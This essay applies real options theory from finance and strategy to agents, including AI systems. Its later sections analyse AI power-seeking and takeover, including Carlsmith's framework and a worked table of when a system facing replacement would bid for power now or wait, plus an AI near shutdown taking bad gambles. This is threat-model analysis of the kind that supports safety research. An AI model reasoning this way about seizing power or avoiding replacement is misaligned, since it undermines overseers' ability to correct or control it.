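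Taleb also answers critics who compare his advice to buying lottery tickets. He says that lotteries are overpriced and have a known top prize, whereas the payoff from a discovery such as penicillin has no known limit, and no seller sets a price to prevent researchers from profiting. He calls research a "free option". Because research has no seller, the losses of option buyers are weak evidence about laboratories. But researchers still spend years and money on trials, so research is free only in the sense that nobody charges a premium.

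### What options cost outside markets

An agent without a market keeps its options open by spending on upkeep, accepting delay and specialising less. When the graduate might learn that law served her goal better, keeping both careers open was worth 3 to her. If the medical school charges her 1 to hold her place and she loses another 1.5 from a year's delay, the option leaves her only 0.5 better off. Nobody will quote her a price for the option, so she could easily give up more than it is worth without noticing.

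The loss of specialisation is harder to see because it grows gradually. Suppose an agent has 100 hours to practise two skills and will later need only one of them, with equal probability. If 100 hours make a skill worth 100 and 50 hours make it worth 40, dividing the time evenly gives 40 for certain, while practising only one skill gives 100 or nothing, an average of 50. The returns to practice are convex here, and by Taleb and West's formula the uneven allocation beats the even one by 10. If 50 hours instead made a skill worth 70, dividing the time would be better. So convexity can be a reason to specialise and give up options. Convexity also limits Taleb's advice to spread money over as many trials as possible, since a drug trial with too few patients may find nothing.

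Some holders also fail to use their options. In *The Trouble with Optionality* (2017), Mihir Desai, a finance professor at Harvard, describes students who move from one prestigious job or degree to the next to keep their options open. They intend to use this safety net to take a risk one day, but they keep collecting safety nets out of habit instead.

An option can be worth holding even if it is never used. Most fire insurance never pays out, and a firm that waits for the best moment to invest may be right never to invest. Desai's criticism applies to people who would not act even if acting became worthwhile. If the graduate would switch to law only one time in four when she learned that she should, her option would be worth 0.75, less than the 1 she pays to hold her place. Taleb also accepts that the holder must be willing to act, writing that evolution keeps improvements automatically but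 people have to choose them. An AI system that kept acquiring access and resources out of habit, without ever using them for its goal, would have the same problem.

### Agents that can create disorder

Some agents can influence the uncertainty they face, whereas the buyer of a call on a large company's shares can't make them more volatile. An agent with a convex payoff has a reason to increase that uncertainty. For example, suppose an agent can choose between a sure 10 and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, and will learn the gamble's outcome before choosing. It would give up as much as 5 to widen the possible outcomes from 0 and 20 to −10 and 30. Whether this harms anyone depends on who bears the larger losses.

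When a company has debts, its lenders may bear the losses. Merton pointed out in 1974 that the shares of such a company are a call option on its assets, with the amount owed as the strike price. If the assets are worth more than the debt when it falls due, the shareholders repay it and keep the rest. If not, they can leave the company to the lenders. Michael Jensen and William Meckling (1976) argued that this gives owners a reason to prefer riskier projects, even ones that lower the company's total value.

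Suppose a company owes 80, due next year, and must choose between two projects:

| Project | Company's assets next year | Owners receive | Lenders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Risky, even odds | 150 or 30 (average 90) | 70 or 0 (average 35) | 80 or 30 (average 55) |

The risky project loses 10 on average, but the owners accept it because they gain 15 while the lenders lose 25. This is the reverse of Myers's example, in which the owners turned down a good project because the lenders would take part of the gain.

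Lenders who foresee this will pay only 55 for the company's promise of 80. The owners then get 55 from the lenders and an average of 35 from the project, a total of 90. If they could commit to the safe project, they would get 80 from the lenders and 20 from the project, a total of 100. The freedom to choose the project later costs them 10, so they would do better to sign a contract that commits them to the safe one.

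The owners' temptation depends on how much they have at stake. With these projects, they prefer the risky one only if their share of the safe outcome is below 50, which means the company owes more than 50. Future earnings count as part of the stake. If the owners with a debt of 80 also expected to earn 40 in later years, provided the company survived, the safe project would give them 60 and the risky one an average of 55.

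Other agents behave the same way if their losses stop at some floor, they are already close to it, and they keep the gains. An AI system that cares only about its own future rewards and expects its operators to replace it soon could meet all three conditions. Because it has little left to lose, it may accept a gamble that is bad on average for everyone affected. Giving it something to lose, such as a longer period of operation if it behaves well, would raise its stake, just as future earnings raise the owners' stake.

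But being close to shutdown doesn't limit the losses of an agent whose goal concerns the world outside it. If the robot in the off-switch game destroys something its owner values, the loss counts fully against its goal even if nobody will run the robot again. To predict whether an agent will gamble, we therefore need to know which losses count against its goal.

### Stress and learning in AI systems

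Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, apply antifragility to AI safety. They argue that developers should keep exposing systems to controlled stress during deployment, so that each failure prepares the system for worse ones. They don't think passing a fixed set of tests is enough, because new attacks and unfamiliar situations keep appearing.

They measure a system's weakness by its "robustness gap". Let $\pi^*$ be the plan that is truly best, $\pi^\dagger$ the plan that seems best to a system with mistaken beliefs, and $V$ the value of a plan in the real world. The gap is

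$$\Delta = V(\pi^*) - V(\pi^\dagger)$$

and an antifragile system would shrink it over time. Jin and Lee cite a theorem that in any environment with at least three states and two steps, some set of mistaken beliefs makes the plan that seems best catastrophically bad. They conclude that such failures are inevitable in complex systems. The theorem shows only that such mistakes are possible, though, and not that a particular system makes them.

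This also isn't quite antifragility as Taleb and Douady define it, because their definition compares how one fixed response performs under more and less variation. Jin and Lee want the response to improve through learning, which requires someone or something to identify the failure and correct it. They accept that reliability calls for caution, and propose testing in simulations or on a small scale, where developers can recover from failures. Being able to recover is essential, because the damage a test causes can outweigh the benefit of finding a flaw. Suppose a test costs $1 and has a 10% chance of revealing a flaw that would later cost $50. The test then gains $4 on average. If it also has a 5% chance of causing $100 of damage, it loses $1 on average.

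De la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez (2026), in *When Stress Becomes Signal*, looked for signs of antifragility in groups of language models that work together. They tested five such systems, including a debate between models and a team of specialists, on 50 requests to assess a bank's risks. They then repeated each request in ten versions with contradictions, extra detail, ambiguous references or outdated information. An automatic judge scored the answers from 0 to 1. Average scores fell by 32% to 35% on the altered requests in all five systems.

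The researchers nevertheless report a positive "Jensen gap" for every system, which they call "antifragility-compatible". To calculate it, they fitted a formula that predicts the judge's scores from the amount of stress in each request, then ran the formula backwards to infer how much stress each answer seemed to reflect. The gap is positive when this inferred stress varies more than the stress they had designed into the requests. They say that a positive gap doesn't mean better performance, but may show where a system could learn. The system with the largest gap, an ensemble of independent analysts, also had the largest fall in quality.

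The evidence for an opportunity to learn is weak, because none of the systems learned during the experiment. On average, the formula explained less than half of the variation in the scores, so some of the extra spread could be noise that running the formula backwards would turn into apparent differences in stress. The fall in quality doesn't show whether the systems gain from disorder, since quality can fall as stress rises and still be a convex function of stress. To test for Taleb and Douady's kind of antifragility, researchers could compare the quality of answers under constant medium stress with the average quality under low and high stress.

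### From an agent's own options to everyone's

Some participants in online AI-safety discussions use the value of options to argue that an advanced AI system would leave people free. They reason that the system can't predict what it will need in the distant future, so it should keep many futures within reach and avoid irreversible actions. On this view, people produce discoveries and ideas that the system might not come up with itself, so coercing or killing people would close off futures. The system should therefore preserve their freedom for its own benefit, even if no one teaches it human values.

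The argument starts with the futures the system can reach, but its conclusion is about the futures anyone can reach. Suppose people could use a piece of land in five ways, and an AI system could use it in two. If the system took the land from the people, the total number of options would fall from five to two, but the system's own would rise from none to two. An agent that wanted to preserve the most options for everyone would leave the land alone, while one that wanted the most for itself would take it. If the system is unsure which of its two uses it will need, it has even more reason to keep both.

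The value of waiting does give such a system some reason for restraint. Suppose removing the people would be permanent, and there is a 10% chance that the system will soon learn that it needs them for something worth 30. The expected loss from removing them now is 3, so by Bernanke's test the system should wait if it would lose less than 3 by delaying. But this reason lasts only as long as the system expects to learn something, and it protects people only as a resource. The system might get most of the benefit by keeping a few scientists and the contents of the libraries. People who remain free could also switch the system off, which would close nearly all its futures.

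The off-switch game provides a better argument for leaving people free, because the robot in it learns about its goal from its owner's choices. But that argument works only because the robot's goal is already to do what is best for her. Developers could also give a system a direct concern for other people's options. They would then have to decide whose options count and how to compare them, and train the system to care about the answer. The argument examined in this section was supposed to make that kind of work unnecessary.

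## Options that nobody guarantees and rivals can close

The seller of a call has to deliver the share if the holder exercises, and for a listed option a clearing house steps in when the seller can't. An agent with several futures open to it has no such guarantee. A medical school can withdraw a graduate's place, a rival can build on the site a firm wanted, and operators can revoke an AI system's access or switch it off.

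### Sellers who may not pay

The nearest financial case is an option whose seller may go bankrupt, which Herb Johnson and René Stulz (1987) called a "vulnerable option". In their model, the holder receives the promised payoff or the seller's remaining assets, whichever is smaller. Suppose the seller of the 120/80 call has only 15. The call then pays 15 or 0 and is worth 7.5 instead of 10. If the share can go to 140 or 60, the holder is owed 40 when it rises but still gets at most 15, so the wider swing adds no value. The wider swing can even make the call worthless if the seller loses heavily whenever the share rises.

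The risk of default is also a reason to exercise early. The holder of an American call with a strike of 90 can collect 10 today or wait for an average payoff of 15. If there is a chance $q$ that the seller will be unable to pay anything later, regardless of the share price, waiting averages $15(1-q)$, so the holder should exercise now if $q$ is above one third. With a strike of 70, the call has no time value, so any risk of default is enough to justify exercising now. With a strike of 100, the holder has nothing to collect today and should wait whatever the risk.

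Financial economists can price the risk that an option's seller will default. The doctoral dissertation *Incorporating default risk into the Black-Scholes model using stochastic barrier option pricing* derives a formula for options when a party may default at any time before expiry. After a default, the option holder still has a claim on whatever the seller has left, but an agent that loses an open future usually has no claim on anyone.

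### What makes a choice an option

Management researchers have argued about how closely a choice must resemble a contract to count as an option. Tewari summarises one influential answer as three conditions: a credible right, a limit on the possible loss and a meaningful decision later about whether to exercise the right. The graduate's place at medical school meets all three if the school honours its offers. If she had only a vague hope of becoming a doctor, she would still have a decision to make, but she would have no right to exercise.

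*What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) focuses mainly on how the holder behaves. The buyer of a call option can't improve the share, and its market price doesn't depend on what she does. A firm developing a new technology, however, learns by acting. If a test fails, the managers learn only that this design has failed with these customers so far. They can always try another design or another market, so nobody can prove that the project will never succeed. At one company Adner and Levinthal spoke to, people used "death row" for projects that the company had decided to end but that kept surviving.

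The downside is therefore limited only if the firm actually stops. The project worth 100 will cost either 60 or 180, with equal odds, and spending the first 20 reveals which. If the firm always stops after bad news, starting is worth 10 on average. If it finishes the expensive version anyway, it loses 80 instead of 20. Starting loses money on average if managers fail to stop more than one in three bad projects. *Real Options Meet Organizational Theory* (2007) adds that integrating an option into a firm's routines and culture makes it more expensive to abandon.

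As a remedy, Adner and Levinthal propose setting in advance the project's goal and the conditions for abandoning the project. But a firm that follows these rules may miss a discovery it had not planned to make. Adner and Levinthal conclude that option theory suits an overseas factory or a licence better than open-ended research, and they object to calling every sequence of investments an option.

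The journal published replies alongside the article. In *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow argue that option value requires only later choices and some preferential access to their results, and that rigid conditions for stopping ignore what a firm learns along the way. In their illustration, an expedition sails up an unknown river to mine gold inland, finds the gold closer to the coast than expected, and builds a railway instead of relying on boats. They blame failures to stop on poor management, not on the theory. In *Real options pricing and organizations*, Kogut and Kulatilaka (2004) expect organisations to develop rules of thumb that counter such biases.

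Adner and Levinthal replied in *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004) that the trade-off between stopping efficiently and discovering new possibilities is real, and that their critics had mistaken it for a problem of implementation. According to *Deepening the real options debate*, a defense of real options theory written two decades later, the exchange left the impression that the theory had lost.

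McGrath and colleagues are right that an agent can gain from choosing late without listing its choices in advance. But Adner and Levinthal's objection still applies to any estimate of that gain, because the calculation assumes that the agent will stop when stopping is best. The requirement of preferential access also matters more than its brief statement suggests, because if anyone can take up an opportunity, its being open today is little evidence that it will be open tomorrow.

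### When the opportunity may vanish

McDonald and Siegel's rule tells a firm to invest when a project is worth $\beta/(\beta-1)$ times its cost. Suppose the unused opportunity can vanish at random, at a rate of $\lambda$ a year, while a finished project is safe. Since a constant risk works like discounting, the option's value must now grow at $r+\lambda$ on average instead of $r$ while it survives, and $\beta$ is the positive solution of

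$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\beta(\beta-1) + (r-\delta)\beta = r + \lambda$$

With the interest rate $r$ and the yield missed by waiting $\delta$ both at 4%, a volatility of 20%, and a project worth exactly its cost of 1 today, the results are:

| Yearly rate of loss | Threshold | Value of the option | Chance of ever investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 10% | 1.46 | 0.14 | 35% |
| 25% | 1.30 | 0.10 | 34% |
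| 100% | 1.15 | 0.05 | 35% |

A firm that could lose its investment opportunity accepts a smaller gain than a firm with a secure one, but it is less likely to invest because the opportunity often disappears first. Even if the opportunity lasts only a year on average, the firm should wait until the project is worth 15% more than its cost. The risk of losing the opportunity has a larger effect on an agent that otherwise loses nothing by waiting and so would never invest. At a 10% rate of loss, that agent invests once the project is worth 1.8 times its cost.

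All this assumes that investing puts the agent out of danger. Suppose the project pays a yearly income with no trend, and the interest rate and volatility are as before. Without any risk of loss, the firm invests when the income reaches 8% of the cost. If the unused opportunity has a 10% chance of being lost each year but the finished project is safe, that threshold falls to 5.8%. If the same event would also destroy the finished project, the firm should wait until the income reaches about 20% of the cost, because investing early no longer avoids the risk and the project is worth less. An agent that may soon be switched off therefore has a reason to rush only those steps whose benefits would outlast it.

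### Rivals who also choose

A constant $\lambda$ treats the risk from a rival as fixed, but real rivals also choose when to move, and each knows that the other is choosing. Suppose two firms can build the widget factory, but there is room for only one. The factory gains \$300 if built now and \$386 on average if built after a year's wait. If both firms wait, each has an even chance of getting the site next year, worth \$193 on average. If both try today, each has an even chance of gaining \$300, worth \$150 on average. If only one tries today, it gets the full \$300 and the other gets nothing. Each firm does better by trying today whatever the other does, so both try, and each gets \$150 on average instead of \$193.

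If rival firms can invest at any moment, the race is harsher. A firm that expects its rival to invest when the project is worth 1.46 times its cost will plan to invest at 1.45. The rival will then do best to invest at 1.44, and so on, until the project is worth only what it costs and neither firm gains anything. No random rate of loss would push the threshold that low. In Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's (1985) model of two firms adopting a new technology, the loser can still adopt later, so the race stops when going first is worth no more than going second.

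Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, studied firms that can keep adding capacity in the same market. He found that competition "drastically erodes" the value of waiting and leads firms to invest at a net present value close to zero. Novy-Marx (2009), in *Preempting Preemptive Investment*, restates the result in a form that gives simple numbers. If 1% more output lowers the price by $\eta$%, each of $n$ equal firms builds when new capacity is worth

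$$\frac{1}{1-\eta/n}$$

times its cost, allowing for what its rivals will build later. With $\eta$ at 0.5, a monopolist waits until new capacity is worth twice its cost. Two firms wait for 1.33 times and ten firms for 1.05 times.

These firms may still delay building. Suppose the interest rate is 4%, capacity never wears out, and without new building the price would have no trend and a volatility of 20%. Even perfectly competitive firms then build only when the price is twice the level that would cover their costs if the price kept fluctuating freely. They know that other firms will build whenever the price goes any higher, so it can fall from there but not rise. Delay therefore doesn't show that firms' options to wait are worth anything.

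### Where waiting survives

In Grenadier's model, firms commit to their investment plans at the start and never react to each other. As Novy-Marx recounts, Kerry Back and Dirk Paulsen objected in 2009 that real firms would react, and showed that firms that do may compete away the whole value of waiting.

Competition does not always make firms invest early. Novy-Marx finds several patterns of behaviour that no firm would want to abandon on its own. In one, the firms invest as early as they would under perfect competition. In another, they wait as long as the firms in Grenadier's model. In a third, they share a monopoly's profits because each would build immediately if the other built early. That threat works only if each firm can see at once what the other is doing, and Novy-Marx doesn't claim to know which pattern would emerge. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that two firms may both adopt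 a new technology late if the first to move would gain little before the other followed.

He also doubts that a leader can permanently close a market by building early. In the standard models that predict this, demand never grows and equipment never wears out, so firms compete for a last opportunity to build. If demand grows or equipment wears out, new opportunities keep coming, and the smaller firm builds to protect its share of them.

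Rivals can also make waiting more attractive, if the first to move reveals information to the others. Suppose two neighbours can each drill a well for 100, and the wells are equally likely to both be worth 180 or both be worth 40. A neighbour who drills first gains 10 on average. One who waits for the result and drills only after a success gains 40 on average, minus the cost of the delay. Each would like the other to go first, so both may wait too long. *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, a survey of such models, stresses whether the first or second mover has the advantage, how information is revealed, and how many firms compete. An agent with rivals needs to know these things to decide whether to hurry.

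### Gaining by giving up a choice

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that giving up a choice can strengthen one's position against others. Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same good, and its price is 12 minus the total amount they sell. If they choose their amounts at the same time, each sells 4 and earns 16. If one firm first installs machinery that can only produce exactly 6, the other does best by selling 3. The price is then 3, so the first firm earns 18 and the second earns 9.

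Once its rival has settled on 3, the first firm would like to cut back to 4.5 and earn 20.25. But if it had kept the freedom to do so, its rival would not have settled on 3, and each would earn 16. This is consistent with $E[\max] \geq \max E$, which holds everyone else's behaviour fixed, because here the rival behaves differently when the firm has fewer choices.

According to *Quantifying the Strategic Option Value*, it is well established in game theory and the study of industries that an irreversible investment can influence rivals in the investor's favour. The investment has this effect only if the rival notices the commitment, believes it and hasn't made one of its own. If both firms install machinery that can only produce 6 units, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything.

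Uncertainty can make flexibility the better choice again. Suppose the 12 in the price formula is equally likely to turn out to be 17 or 7. The committed firm still earns 18 on average, but two firms that choose after learning the demand average 18.8 each. The first firm then does better by waiting, even though it gives up its influence over its rival's choice.

### A bid for power and its alternative

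In his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers what an AI system would give up by seeking power, while most arguments about power-seeking focus on whether power would be useful to the system. He compares the system's best "rogue" option, a plan to gain power in ways people didn't intend, with its best option that involves no such plan. The comparison applies only if the system makes and carries out plans, considers rogue ones, and cares about results far enough in the future that it would have time to use the power. A system that must finish a coding task in ten minutes may have no time to benefit from extra computers.

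One way to write the comparison is that the system goes rogue if

$$p(a-i) + (1-p)f > s$$

where $p$ is the chance of success. Carlsmith calls the other factors ambition, the value $a$ of the power it would gain; inhibition, its dislike $i$ of what it would have to do on the way; failure aversion, which lowers the worth $f$ of a failed attempt; and satisfaction, the worth $s$ of the best alternative. His example is an employee with an even chance of stealing \$10 million from her company. If she succeeds, she has to abandon her normal life and live under another name. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, what happens if she gets caught, and how much she likes her job.

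Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI takeover is simple only because it assumes a system so powerful that it could easily take over in many ways. Then $p$ is close to 1, and the system can find a route that avoids its inhibitions, so even a slight advantage from power is enough to favor takeover. Without that assumption, the system's alternative to takeover matters a great deal. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of his account, gives the example of someone who wants to spend the week with family and to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would let this person check the paperclip again and again, but it would take a month away from home, so staying home could easily be better.

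The comparison also changes if the system can wait. Suppose success is worth 100 to it, after subtracting its inhibitions, and failure is worth 0. A bid has a 40% chance of success today and would have a 70% chance next year, but there is a 60% chance that the operators will replace the system before then. These are the results for different terms of cooperation:

| Worth of cooperating if it stays in operation | Worth of replacement to it | Bid now | Wait | Best plan |
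|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 40 | 34 | Bid now |
| 80 | 10 | 40 | 38 | Bid now |
| 50 | 45 | 40 | 55 | Wait, then bid if still in operation |
| 80 | 45 | 40 | 59 | Cooperate in both years |

In the first row, the system would have waited if it had been sure of staying in operation. The prospect of replacement makes it act while its chances are still poor, just as the risk of losing an opportunity lowers a firm's investment threshold. In the second row, better terms for a system in operation don't help, because the system will probably be replaced before it can benefit from them. Better treatment after replacement removes the reason to act early, but in the third row it only delays the bid. So if a system expects its chances to improve, its good behaviour today is weak evidence that it will behave well later.

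Replacement matters this much only if the system's goal depends on its own operation, or if its successor would pursue something else. A system whose goal is to cure a disease loses little if a better researcher with the same goal replaces it. But a system that expected a rival to make a bid first would face the same pressure as the two widget firms. Carlsmith also notes in the earlier version that systems with different goals would have to share whatever they gained from a joint bid, which makes such a bid less attractive to each.

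Developers can also change the other terms, by making success less likely (which Carlsmith calls option control) or by training stronger inhibitions (motivation control). Carlsmith points out that societies prevent crime by combining the two. But an improvement in the terms affects a system's choice only as far as the system believes in it. Once the operators have replaced a system, they may gain little by keeping a promise to it, and no clearing house guarantees that they will. They might therefore do better to bind themselves to the promise in advance, in a way the system can verify.
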